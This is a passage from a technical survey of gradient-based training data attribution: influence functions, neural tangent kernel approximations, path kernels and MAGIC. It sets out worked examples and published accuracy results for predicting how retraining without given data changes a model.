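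SOURCE has a clearer advantage when training has several stages, such as pretraining and fine-tuning. It divides training into segments, each with its own average gradient and Hessian. A later segment multiplies the effect of an earlier one by exp(−ηKσ) along each direction. If fine-tuning has the Hessian of the running example and ηK = 1, the effect of pretraining shrinks to 7 per cent in the strong direction and 68 per cent in the weak direction, and is unchanged outside the span.

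The out-of-span part of a query's gradient therefore matters for questions about pretraining data. SOURCE includes this lasting effect, but an influence function computed only from the fine-tuning stage misses it, as with the early changes described in the previous section.

Bae and colleagues used six saved checkpoints in their experiments instead of recording every step. The averages are only approximate when the Hessian changes a lot within a segment. SOURCE also uses EK-FAC to represent each Hessian, so it can give weight to the wrong directions in the same way. Wang and colleagues apply ASTRA to SOURCE to reduce this error.

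### Gradient similarity and normalisation

The method that needs the least compute leaves out the curvature matrix and takes the inner product of the two gradients. This is the influence formula with the identity matrix in place of H, so it multiplies every direction by 1. In the running example, these inner products are the kernel values 1 and 3, and the out-of-span part adds nothing to them. But plain inner products don't account for the overlap between x₁ and x₂, so they give x₁ a positive weight, while the pseudo-inverse gives it −1.

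Many similarity scores also divide by the lengths of the gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them. The out-of-span part then affects the score because it adds to the length of the test gradient. The cosine between the test gradient (1, 2, 5) and the gradient of x₁ is 1/√30 ≈ 0.18, but it is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45 if we use only the in-span part of the test gradient. For x₂, the values are 0.39 and 0.95.

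Both scores change by the same factor, so x₂ still ranks above x₁ for this query, but comparisons between queries can change. A second query with gradient (1, 3, 0) has a cosine of 0.32 with x₁. It looks more closely related to x₁ than the first query does if we use whole gradients, and less closely related if we use in-span parts. A low cosine can therefore mean that a training example has little to do with a query, or that the query depends heavily on parameters that no training example changes.

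Dividing by a quantity that differs between training examples changes the ranking within a query. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) does this because ordinary influence functions tend to pick out the same few outliers and mislabelled examples for many different queries. One version divides each influence by the length of the parameter change that the training example causes. For a model with one output, this cancels the size of the model's error on the example and leaves only its sign, so examples no longer rank highly just because the model fits them badly.

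Another version of the relative score divides by the square root of the example's influence on itself. Under squared loss, this also cancels the size of the error, leaving a division by the square root of the example's leverage. Rescaled influence functions divide by one minus the leverage, which raises the scores of high-leverage examples. The rescaled score estimates the effect of removing an example, while the relative score is meant to find examples whose effect is specific to the query.

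Barshan and colleagues tested relative influence on a convolutional network trained on small photographs. They used both ordinary influence functions and relative influence to list the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test images. The lists from ordinary influence functions contained only 4,869 different examples, and the model gave the correct class of these examples an average probability of 0.51. The lists from relative influence contained about 26,430, with an average probability of 0.93. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they retrained a logistic regression without the top example for each of 100 queries. Removing the top examples by relative influence changed the parameters about a tenth as much as removing the top examples by ordinary influence.

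## How closely does real training follow the linear picture?

A network with three parameters is enough to break the span theorem. Let f(x) = a(w·x), where w combines two input features into one hidden value and a multiplies the result. The parameters start at a = 1 and w = (1, 1). The training input is (1, 0) and the test input is (1, −2). With the parameters in the order a, w₁, w₂, the gradients are

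(1, 1, 0) on the training input and (−1, 1, −2) on the test input

Their inner product is −1 + 1 + 0 = 0, so the test gradient is orthogonal to the training span. The linearised model therefore predicts that the test output stays at −1, whatever the training target is.

Suppose gradient flow trains the real network until its output on the training input rises from 1 to 4. The training output depends on a and w₁ in the same way, and they start equal, so they stay equal. If s is their common value, the training output is s², so training stops at s = 2. The parameters are then a = 2 and w = (2, 1), and the test output is 2 × (2 − 2) = 0 instead of −1.

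The prediction fails because the gradients change during training. When a and w₁ have reached s, the training gradient is (s, s, 0) and the test gradient is (s − 2, s, −2s). Their inner product is 2s(s − 1), which grows from 0 at the start of training to 4 at the end. The training gradient gets longer but keeps its direction, while the test gradient gains a component along it.

Training does not change the first-layer weight w₂, because the second feature is zero in the training input. But that feature contributes a × w₂ × (−2) to the test output, and training doubles a, so the contribution goes from −2 to −4. Later layers can therefore amplify a feature that is absent from the training data, even though its first-layer weight stays the same.

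Training gradients can also change direction during training. If w starts at (0, 1), the initial training gradient is (0, 1, 0), so linearised training would never change a. In the real network, the gradient's first entry becomes nonzero as soon as w₁ does. Gradient flow keeps a² − w₁² constant here, so a has reached 1.25 by the time w₁ reaches 0.75. The resulting displacement, (0.25, 0.75, 0), lies outside the span of the initial training gradient.

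The size of the error depends on how far the training target is from the starting output. With the original starting weights, the test output is (s − 1)² − 1. For a training target of 1.21, s is 1.1 and the test output ends at −0.99, so the linear prediction of −1 is nearly right. In the rough test by Chizat and colleagues, values well below 1 indicate lazy training. Applied to the training input, the test gives about 0.1 for this target and 1.5 for a target of 4.

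*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) splits the linear picture into two conditions. Linearisation requires that each step change the output by roughly the inner product of the current gradient and the step. Fixed features requires that the gradients stay roughly as they were before training. Small enough steps always satisfy linearisation, including in the example above, but fixed features fails there. Whether fixed features holds in practice has to be measured.

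### Networks trained from scratch

Most measurements on networks with random starting weights date from 2020 to 2022 and concern small image classifiers. In *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) trained a ResNet-20 convolutional network on small photographs for a chosen number of epochs (passes through the training data). They then linearised the network at that point and continued training the linearised model.

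The linearised model's error depended heavily on when in training the network was linearised. Linearising after three or four epochs gave at most a third of the error of linearising at the random initial weights. A model linearised after 30 to 90 epochs did as well as a network trained normally for the full 200. By then, training had given the gradients most of what the network needed.

The lazy limit assumes infinite width and tiny steps, so large steps might have caused the gap. To test this, Fort and colleagues continued training the real network at the lowest learning rate that still converged, and compared it with the linearised model from the same point. A substantial gap remained when the comparison started in the first few epochs, but it disappeared when the comparison started later. A low learning rate therefore doesn't make a network of ordinary width lazy early in training.

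*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran, 2022) compares how quickly models improve with more training data. The task was to tell dogs from horses in small synthetic photographs. Each model's error fell roughly as n^(−β), where n is the number of training images and a larger β means that extra data help more.

| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
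|---|---|---|
| Kernel from the network's initial gradients | 0.185 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times as much |
| The network itself | 0.307 | 10 times as much |

A difference in β matters more than a difference in accuracy at a single data set size, because its effect grows with the amount of data. The ordering stayed the same when the learning rate, the batch size and the use of momentum were changed. It also held when the width changed. Networks a quarter as wide and sixteen times as wide both had a β of about 0.28.

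Very wide networks must eventually behave like the infinite-width kernel, which did worse, so widening a network must reduce accuracy at some point. Vyas and colleagues observed this when they trained networks to tell odd digits from even ones in photographs of house numbers. With 1,000 training images and widths of up to 4,096, accuracy first rose with width and then fell towards the kernel's. The guarantee that wide networks are lazy is therefore correct, but the best networks in these experiments were too narrow for it to apply.

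Vyas and colleagues also took the kernel from the end of training and fitted it to the same images. It did about as well as the network, which confirms that the change in the gradients accounts for the gap. But a kernel taken after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images had a β of only about 0.10 when they fitted it to data sets of other sizes. The network does better partly because its kernel keeps improving as the data set grows.

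Fort and colleagues report that the kernel changes rapidly over the first few epochs, then slowly at a constant rate. Vyas and colleagues found no such transition. For about the first half epoch, the network behaved like its initial kernel. After that, the error of the current kernel fell along a straight line on a log-log plot of error against time.

These results are compatible, as Vyas and colleagues note. A straight line on logarithmic scales means that each doubling of training time reduces the error by the same factor. On an ordinary time axis, such a curve drops steeply and then flattens, which looks like a transition. Under either description, gradients measured at the random starting point go out of date within an epoch, while those measured later in training can be reused for longer.

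### When the change in the kernel helps

Linearised models are sometimes more accurate than the networks they approximate. In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) created two-class tasks from a standard set of photographs, labelling each image by the sign of a chosen eigenfunction of a network's initial kernel. The linearised models were more accurate than the networks on these tasks.

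The networks did much better on another set of tasks, in which the class depended on the input's position along a single direction in input space. But in both sets, the same tasks were harder for the networks and the linearised models. The initial kernel can therefore predict the relative difficulty of tasks even when its accuracy predictions are far off.

On the task of separating five of the ten original image classes from the other five, the networks' advantage appeared mainly with large training sets. With few examples, the networks could fit the data without their parameters moving far, so the linearised model stayed accurate. The same reasoning applies to the training target of 1.21 in the two-layer example.

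Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues then looked at how the kernel changes. For the task with five classes on each side, they projected the vector of training labels onto the 50 strongest eigenvectors of the kernel matrix. Linearised training fits these directions fastest. The supplement to *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?* gives the length of the projection as a percentage of the length of the whole vector, for 12,000 training images:

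| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet (small convolutional network) | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

For random labels the figure would be about 6 per cent, so the initial kernels already suited the task to some degree. Training then reshaped each kernel to fit the labels, and the networks whose kernels changed most in this way were also the most accurate. The kernel's alignment with the function being learned grew far more than its alignment with other functions. The kernel changes similarly in the two-layer example, where its value for the training input with itself grows from 2 to 8, so the network learns faster as training proceeds.

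In one experiment, a ResNet-18 was trained on labels from the 400th eigenfunction of its initial kernel. Two linear models were then compared, one using the initial kernel and the other using the kernel from the end of training. The model with the trained kernel fitted the training data much faster than the model with the initial kernel, but was much less accurate on new images, about as inaccurate as the network itself. The kernel had adapted to the particular training labels within a few epochs, and on this task the adaptation was overfitting.

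### Can a fixed kernel do without feature learning?

In the infinite-width limit, each hidden unit keeps computing its initial function while the output changes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

When a linearised model trains on task A and then on task B, its kernel stays the same, so task A affects the result only by changing the function from which task B starts. If both tasks depend on whether a photograph contains an eye, but with opposite labels, the earlier training is a handicap because the model starts task B with the wrong predictions. By contrast, a network that had learned to detect eyes could keep the detector and reverse the sign of one output weight.

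Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, argues that an infinitely wide network does not need to learn features, because it contains every possible feature from the start. The network's output is an average over all hidden features, each multiplied by an output weight. Learning features makes useful ones more common, and raising their output weights has the same effect on the average. Sernau proves that changes to the output weights can replace any such change in the features, provided the initial features cover the whole space smoothly.

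This establishes that suitable output weights exist, but training also has to find them from limited data. With frozen features the span theorem holds exactly, so gradient descent can reach only weighted sums of the n kernel functions of the training inputs. The output weights that imitate feature learning need not produce such a sum. Sernau replies that gradient descent on the output weights stops only where no small change would help. But when a model has more parameters than examples, there are many such stopping points, which fit the training data equally well but give different predictions on new inputs. The lower bounds that Ghorbani and colleagues proved also apply to infinitely wide networks, even though these contain all the features.

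Sernau instead blames the optimiser, because the standard kernel describes plain gradient descent while most networks train with Adam. Sernau derives a kernel for a variant of Adam that divides each step by an average over all hidden units, rather than by a separate number for each parameter. This variant rescales the coefficients in the kernel sum and, unlike ordinary Adam, keeps the displacement inside the training span.

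Sernau trained six-layer language models with one of several alternatives in place of the feed-forward blocks (the parts that process each token separately). The standard kernel version did worse than frozen-feature blocks of the same width trained with Adam. Neither version could learn features in those blocks, so the lack of feature learning can't explain the difference. With the Adam-like kernel, the difference nearly disappeared at every width tested.

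The claim that the new kernel closes the performance gap therefore refers to the gap with frozen features. Sernau expects the kernel to match fully trained blocks as the width goes to infinity, but leaves the test to future work. The result is good evidence that researchers have attributed a difference between optimisers to feature learning in some comparisons. It can't explain the gap that Vyas and colleagues found when they trained the networks and the kernels with the same optimiser.

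### Fine-tuning with a prompt

Pretraining matters here because a pretrained network already has useful features, so its weights may need to move only a little. Malladi and colleagues studied language models trained to fill in missing words. There are two common ways to turn such a model into, for example, a classifier of film reviews. Standard fine-tuning adds a new output layer. Prompt-based fine-tuning appends a sentence with a gap, such as "It was ___", and compares the model's scores for "great" and "terrible".

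On 14 language tasks, regression with the pretrained model's kernel performed well only with a meaningful prompt. Where it performed well, the kernel could often describe the course of fine-tuning too.

Malladi and colleagues propose an explanation based on the loss derivatives rᵢ, which multiply the gradients in every training step. A good prompt turns the task into one that the model was trained on during pretraining, so its answers are nearly right at the start of fine-tuning. The derivatives are therefore small, and the parameters need to move only a little. Malladi and colleagues prove that fine-tuning can be lazy in very wide networks if the initial derivatives vanish as the width grows. A randomly initialised output layer can't meet this condition, because its first answers are arbitrary however good the pretrained model is.

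Since fine-tuning usually relies on Adam, they also derived a kernel for it. Early in training, and with a small learning rate, Adam moves every parameter by about the same amount, so only the sign of each entry of the loss gradient matters. The kernel is then

g(x)·sign(g(x′))

where x′ is the training input. In the earlier example with training gradient (2, 1) and test gradient (1, −2), this kernel is 2 + 1 = 3 between the training input and itself and 1 − 2 = −1 between the test input and the training input. Raising the training output by 3 therefore lowers the test output by 1, which is the result found earlier for Adam. The ordinary kernel gives zero.

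Swapping the kernel's two inputs changes its value, and this asymmetry complicates the regression. The kernel also describes only the early stage of training. Malladi and colleagues cite a proof that no kernel can describe Adam in general when batches are large. So a fine-tuning run can stop following any single kernel if it lasts long enough, even if its gradients stay nearly fixed.

### Holding the weights near the pretrained model

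Instead of hoping that fine-tuning is lazy, one can force it to be. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues penalise the squared distance from the pretrained weights and derive bounds on the result. Let D be the distance from the initial training outputs to the targets, and let L be the largest change in the outputs per unit of parameter movement. With a constant penalty of strength λ and squared loss, they prove that

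‖θₜ − θ₀‖ ≤ 2LD (1 − exp(−λt)) / λ

Without a penalty, the right-hand side becomes 2LDt, which grows for as long as training lasts. With a penalty, it never exceeds 2LD/λ.

They then bound the difference between the training outputs of the network and those of its linearisation by

2L²D (4MD/λ + 1) (t − (1 − exp(−λt))/λ)

where M limits how quickly the gradients change as the parameters move. A stronger penalty shrinks the term with M, which represents the curvature of the network. The 1 beside it doesn't shrink, and the whole bound keeps growing with time. Even for an exactly linear model, with M = 0, the bound is not zero. The reason is that the proof compares the penalised network with a linearised model trained without the penalty, so part of the permitted difference comes from the penalty itself. The theorem supports the general idea that staying close preserves linearity, but it can't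 guarantee a close match over a long run.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa base, a language model with 125 million parameters, which is small by current standards. They used LoRA on two tasks, judging whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and whether film reviews are positive (SST-2). The output gap in the table is the length of the vector of differences between the fine-tuned model's outputs and the linearised model's.

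| Task | Penalty λ | Distance from pretrained weights | Output gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 80.2% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 3.33 | 93.0% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

Moderate penalties reduced accuracy only a little, and in some cases raised it slightly. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on CoLA and two on SST-2.

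The gain in linearity was modest. On SST-2, the strongest penalty made the distance from the pretrained weights 8.6 times shorter but reduced the gap between the outputs of the network and its linearisation by only 39 per cent. A weak penalty increased the gap. If the gap came only from the network's curvature at a given set of parameters, it would shrink roughly with the square of the distance, or more than 70-fold. But the two models train separately and can end at different parameters, which adds to the gap.

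The kernel was more useful for ranking tasks, as it had been for image classifiers. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues calculated the kernel's condition number, which is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest after adding a small constant to both. A high value means the model learns far more slowly in some directions than in others. When they fine-tuned the same two layers on four tasks, the order of the condition numbers matched the order of the final test losses exactly. The calculation needed only 32 examples per task and took about four minutes for the largest data set, compared with almost 13 hours for fine-tuning a similar set of layers.

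Four tasks is a small sample, and the measure was much less reliable for choosing which parameters to train. On CoLA, training the key matrices of three attention layers instead of their query and value matrices reduced the condition number from 7,503 to 2,320, but accuracy barely changed, from 73.4 to 73.3 per cent.

*Curvature-Guided LoRA* (Zheng and Proutiere, 2026) uses the linearised model to design a fine-tuning method. LoRA can change the weights in fewer ways than full fine-tuning, so it can produce fewer patterns of output changes. In the linearised model, each method achieves the projection of the required changes onto the patterns available to it. In the running example, full training achieves the required changes of 2 and 3. If only the first parameter could move, both outputs would have to change equally, and the best fit would be 2.5 for each. Their method sets LoRA's starting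 matrices to minimise the difference between LoRA's projection and that of full fine-tuning.

Zheng and Proutiere's method learned faster and performed better than existing versions of LoRA on standard language tasks. This supports the linear picture only indirectly, since a linearised model can help identify good starting matrices without accurately predicting the final outputs. They also warn that in large language models even small parameter changes can produce large differences in loss.

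The language-model experiment that most closely matches the linear picture is still the one by Chen and colleagues on subliminal learning, which trained only a single vector in a frozen model. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many layers at once, and a change in one layer alters the gradients in the others, just as *a* altered the effect of w₂ in the two-layer example.

### Exact path kernels

If the gradients change during training, one can record them along the way. Under gradient descent, each step is still a combination of the training gradients at that moment. The change in a test output during the step is the inner product of the step with the test gradient, averaged along the straight line between the old parameters and the new ones. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, so it involves no approximation. Adding up the steps gives

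f_T(x) − f₀(x) = −η Σₛ Σᵢ rᵢ,ₛ ḡₛ(x)·gₛ(xᵢ)

where gₛ(xᵢ) is the gradient of training example i at the start of step s, rᵢ,ₛ is its loss derivative at that point, and ḡₛ(x) is the average test gradient along the step. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, calls the kernel built from these inner products the exact path kernel.

In the two-layer example, suppose a single step raises both a and w₁ from 1 to 2. The test gradient is (−1, 1, −2) at the start and (0, 2, −4) at the end. The average of the two is (−0.5, 1.5, −3), and its inner product with the displacement (1, 1, 0) is 1, which is exactly how much the test output rose.

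Earlier versions, which Bell calls discrete path kernels, use only the test gradient at the start of each step. In this example, they give zero for a single step, the same wrong answer as the linearised model, and 0.9 if training covers the same distance in ten equal steps. The exact version avoids this error by calculating extra gradients within each step. On 100 test points, Bell found that the exact kernel's predictions matched the network's extremely closely.

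The path kernel extends a form of the span theorem to real networks. At each moment, training can change a test output only through the part of the current test gradient that lies in the span of the current training gradients. The path kernel also divides the total change exactly among the training examples, as the kernel sum does for a linearised model.

But the restriction becomes much weaker. A test gradient that lies outside the span at the start may not stay outside it, and the training gradients from different steps can together span many more dimensions. With 1,000 examples and 10,000 steps, there are up to 10 million training gradients. Bell found that a fairly small number of directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in gradients recorded from image classifiers, so the effective number of dimensions can be far lower. Storage is also an obstacle, since saving the parameters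 of a model the size of RoBERTa base at each of 10,000 steps would take about 5 terabytes.

A more serious limitation is that a path kernel describes one training run after the fact, whereas an ordinary kernel exists before training and applies to any set of targets. If the training target in the two-layer example were 9 instead of 4, a and w₁ would reach 3 and the test output would rise by 4. Scaling up the result for the target of 4 would predict a rise of only about 2.67, because the longer run passes through gradients that the shorter run never reached. Removing a training example also changes the path and therefore the kernel, so the recorded contributions don't predict the effect of the removal.

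## How well do gradient-based influence estimates predict retraining?

Removing a single training example often changes a model too little to measure, so researchers usually test influence estimates on larger random removals. The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, for example, 1 per cent of it.
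2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on the query, usually the loss.
3. Predict the same outputs by adding up the influence estimates of the examples left out.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted and by actual output, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

A score of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and unrelated rankings score 0 on average. Published scores are usually averages over many queries.

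The score compares only ranks, so it is unaffected by errors in size. These include the leverage error of ordinary influence functions if all examples have similar leverage. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the true effects add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual effects over random subsets equals the correlation between the estimated and true influences. Errors on the few examples with large influence therefore lower this correlation the most.

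Random removals also rarely test the span limit. If a prediction depends on two redundant training examples, randomly leaving out 1 per cent of the data removes both only about once in 10,000 draws. An estimate can therefore score close to 1 and still fail to predict the effect of removing every example of a certain kind.

Randomness between training runs has the opposite effect, because it can lower the score of a good estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

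(prediction − average output over runs)² + variance of the output between runs

An estimate based only on the data cannot predict the variation between retrained models that comes from random starting weights and data order. Suppose that removing random subsets changes a query's average output with a standard deviation of 1, and that this randomness adds noise with a standard deviation of 3. A perfect prediction of the average would then have a correlation of only 1/√(1 + 9) ≈ 0.32 with the outputs of single retrained models. Averaging nine retrained models per subset would raise this to 0.71. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the retraining is.

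### Early failures

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared influence estimates with the effects of removing single examples. They began with networks trained to classify iris flowers, which were small enough for them to calculate the exact Hessian. The rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay. Without it, the Hessian had no inverse, so they added damping, and the correlation was 0.51. Increasing the width from 8 to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and the correlation was also lower for deeper networks.

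Crude approximations of the Hessian can't explain these results. Randomness is also unlikely to, because each retraining run started from the trained weights and used the whole data set at every step. Two possible causes remain, which the experiment doesn't separate: flat directions outside the training span, and gradients that change as the parameters move. In deeper networks, the loss curved more sharply and the predicted parameter changes were less accurate, which suggests that changing gradients are a cause. The Hessian is singular without weight decay, which suggests that flat directions are a cause.

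Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). The table gives rank correlations for the test image with the highest loss.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
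| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

Estimates were better with weight decay for every network on MNIST, but worse for three of the five networks on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from one query and 40 training images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 could easily be due to chance.

On ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs, the correlations were below 0.15, but the retraining itself was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues continued training for two epochs without removing anything, the loss fell by 0.68 on one test image and rose by 0.07 on the other. Changes of this size can easily hide the effect of removing one photograph, so the low correlations don't show that the estimates were wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of examples instead.

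### A different question

*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) divides the difference between influence estimates and the results of retraining into five parts.

The warm-start gap is the difference between the results of retraining from the original starting weights and continuing from the trained ones. In the running example, removing x₂ and retraining from the starting weights lowers the test output by 2. If we instead continue from the trained weights, x₁ is already fitted, so the weights don't change and the effect is 0, as the influence function predicts. The gap comes from the span limit, because without x₂ no training example determines the second parameter and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value.

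The other four parts have different causes:

- **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the estimated parameters close to the trained ones, which ordinary retraining doesn't do.
- **Non-convergence gap:** if training stopped before reaching a minimum, further training changes the model even when no example is removed.
- **Linearisation error:** the estimate uses a derivative in place of the full change. The leverage error belongs here.
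- **Solver error:** the product with the inverse Hessian is only approximate.

Bae and colleagues argue that the first three parts are differences between questions, not mistakes. They call the answer to the question that influence functions do address the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. The question is how the parameters would change if we raised the loss on one training example while keeping the outputs on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to their present values. For squared loss and trained parameters θₛ, it means minimising

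(1/2n) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ;θ) − f(xⱼ;θₛ))² − (1/n) ℓᵢ(θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θₛ‖²

The first term compares the new outputs with the trained model's outputs rather than with the targets. The trained model is therefore the best solution before the example is removed, even if its training stopped early.

The experiment tested the influence estimates by deleting 20 random training examples, one at a time, for each of several networks. The table gives the rank correlations on MNIST between the estimates and three versions of the true effect of deletion.

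| Network | Retraining from the start | Continuing from trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a correlation of 0.4 in either direction can arise by chance, but the difference between the first and last columns is far too large to be due to chance. In most networks, linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller than the three gaps. Poor curvature estimates were therefore not the main problem here, although these networks were small and the tests didn't include K-FAC.

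The division also helps explain the effect of width. Bae and colleagues found that linearisation error fell as networks became wider, while Basu and colleagues found that estimates became worse. Both can be true because a wider network is closer to linear but also has more directions that the training data do not determine.

The estimates correlate highly with the PBRF, so they approximate it accurately, and Bae and colleagues show that the PBRF is useful for finding mislabelled examples. But these correlations don't show that influence functions predict what the model would have been if it had been retrained without an example. A user needs that prediction to know whether a model would still give an answer if a document had never been in its training data.

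### Training a little further

Many people who want to trace a model's behaviour have only the finished model. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a standard for this case. They continue training the model with and without a training example and compare the outputs, averaging over many random data orders. The comparison cancels the effect of training for longer, so it measures the finished model's sensitivity to the example. This can differ from the example's contribution to the original training, as it does for x₂ in the running example.

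Wei and colleagues compared eight estimation methods with this standard on four tabular datasets, CIFAR-10 and the film-review sentences of SST-2. They averaged over 100 data orders and measured agreement by the cosine between estimated and actual effects. Plain inner products of gradients often agreed well at first, but less and less as training went on. Agreement for several influence functions held steady or improved, though none agreed as well as the inner products did at their best.

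The linearised model predicts part of this pattern. After one step, the effect of leaving out an example is exactly proportional to the inner product of its loss gradient with the query's gradient. Curvature matters only after that, when earlier steps have changed the errors that drive the next ones. Influence functions, which account for curvature, should therefore catch up as training gets longer. They may have failed to do so because of damping, changing gradients or too little further training. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

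Gradient-based estimates agreed with retraining much less on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data. Averaging over more data orders improved agreement in every case, with most of the gain coming from the first 10 to 20. Randomness between runs therefore explains part of the disagreement, but some remained after averaging over 100 orders. TRAK did badly, but it is designed to average over several trained models and was given only one here.

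Estimates can also lose accuracy when nothing is random. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues fixed the order of the data and every other random choice. They trained a language model (BERT) and a ResNet from a saved checkpoint with one example given slightly less weight, then compared the changes in test loss with estimates made at the checkpoint. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps but soon fell to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never high and declined steadily.

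Schioppa and colleagues attribute the decline to parameter divergence. When they gave 16 examples extra weight, the distance between the parameters of the altered and unaltered runs grew roughly exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. They conclude that influence functions can predict only a limited number of further training steps, so testing them against full retraining is a mistake. But their estimates used gradients from a single checkpoint. The decline could mean that these gradients became less accurate as the parameters changed, or that the trained model's output isn't close to linear in the data weights. Only the second explanation would rule out better estimates based on derivatives.

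### Differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids out-of-date gradients by differentiating exactly through every training step. It is the step-by-step derivative described earlier, calculated backwards. Going forwards requires a separate response vector for every training example, while going backwards requires only one vector for the query. For gradient descent, the calculation is:

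1. Start with the query's gradient at the end of training, v_T = g(x).
2. Go back one step at a time. At step t, credit each training example i used in that step with −η ∇ℓᵢ(θₜ)·vₜ₊₁.
3. Update the vector to vₜ = (I − ηHₜ)vₜ₊₁, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the loss used at that step.
4. Add up each example's credits. The total is the exact derivative of the final output with respect to the example's weight.

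In the running example, two steps with η = 0.1 raise the test output by 1.91. The vector starts as (1, 2, 5), and x₂ receives a credit of 0.66 for the second step. Going back one step changes the vector to (0.6, 1.7, 5), and x₂ receives a credit of 0.69 for the first step. The two credits sum to 1.35, so the predicted effect of removing x₂ is −1.35. Two steps on x₁ alone raise the test output by 0.38, so the true effect is −1.53.

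The 5 passes back unchanged and adds nothing to the influence estimate, because both training gradients are zero in that position. In a real network, gradients change during training, so MAGIC also includes early effects that an influence function calculated from the final gradients misses.

The backward calculation needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. MAGIC uses an algorithm called REPLAY, which stores a few of these states and recalculates the rest. For a run of T steps, it needs memory for about log T states and computation equal to about T + T log T training steps.

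Ilyas and Engstrom also change what the estimates have to predict. They fix the starting weights, the order of the data and all other random choices, then ask how this particular run would have gone with different data. The variance between runs is then zero. With 1 per cent of the data removed, they report these scores:

| Model and task | MAGIC | Earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
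| Gemma-2B, instruction tuning with LoRA | 0.97 | no better than chance |

MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms, while those of TRAK and EK-FAC had the wrong order of magnitude.

These results show that a model's output can be almost linear in the data weights even when the network is far from linear in its parameters. The two-layer network from the previous section, f(x) = a(w·x), is a simple example. Suppose its training set has 100 copies of the training input, half with target 2 and half with target 6. Training raises the output on this input to the mean target, 4, and raises the test output from −1 to 0. The linearisation around the starting weights predicts that the test output stays at −1 whatever the targets are. But the derivative with respect to the weight of one example with target 6 predicts that removing that example lowers the test output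 by 0.0100, close to the actual fall of 0.0101.

The prediction becomes less accurate for larger removals. Removing 20 examples with target 6 lowers the test output by 0.242, while the derivative predicts a drop of 0.200. MAGIC's scores also fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more data, up to 20 per cent of it.

With suitable training, a derivative can predict a whole run, so at least some of the decline that Schioppa and colleagues observed probably came from using gradients from one checkpoint. The comparison between MAGIC and earlier methods is harder to interpret, because MAGIC differs from them in several ways. It follows the gradients as they change during training, uses exact curvature and predicts a single run, whereas TRAK is meant to predict an average over runs. ASTRA's improvement over EK-FAC showed that curvature alone can matter a great deal.

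MAGIC doesn't solve the problem of exact fits, where the derivative approaches zero but the true effect of removing an example may not. This seems to have caused little trouble in Ilyas and Engstrom's experiments. One likely reason is that cross-entropy never reaches zero, so training examples keep nonzero loss gradients. Another is that random removals usually leave similar examples in place.

### Conditions and cost

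MAGIC works only if training is smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Doubling a small change in an example's weight should then roughly double the effect of that change. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition. If the effect changes erratically with the weight, no method that adds up fixed scores for the examples can predict it well.

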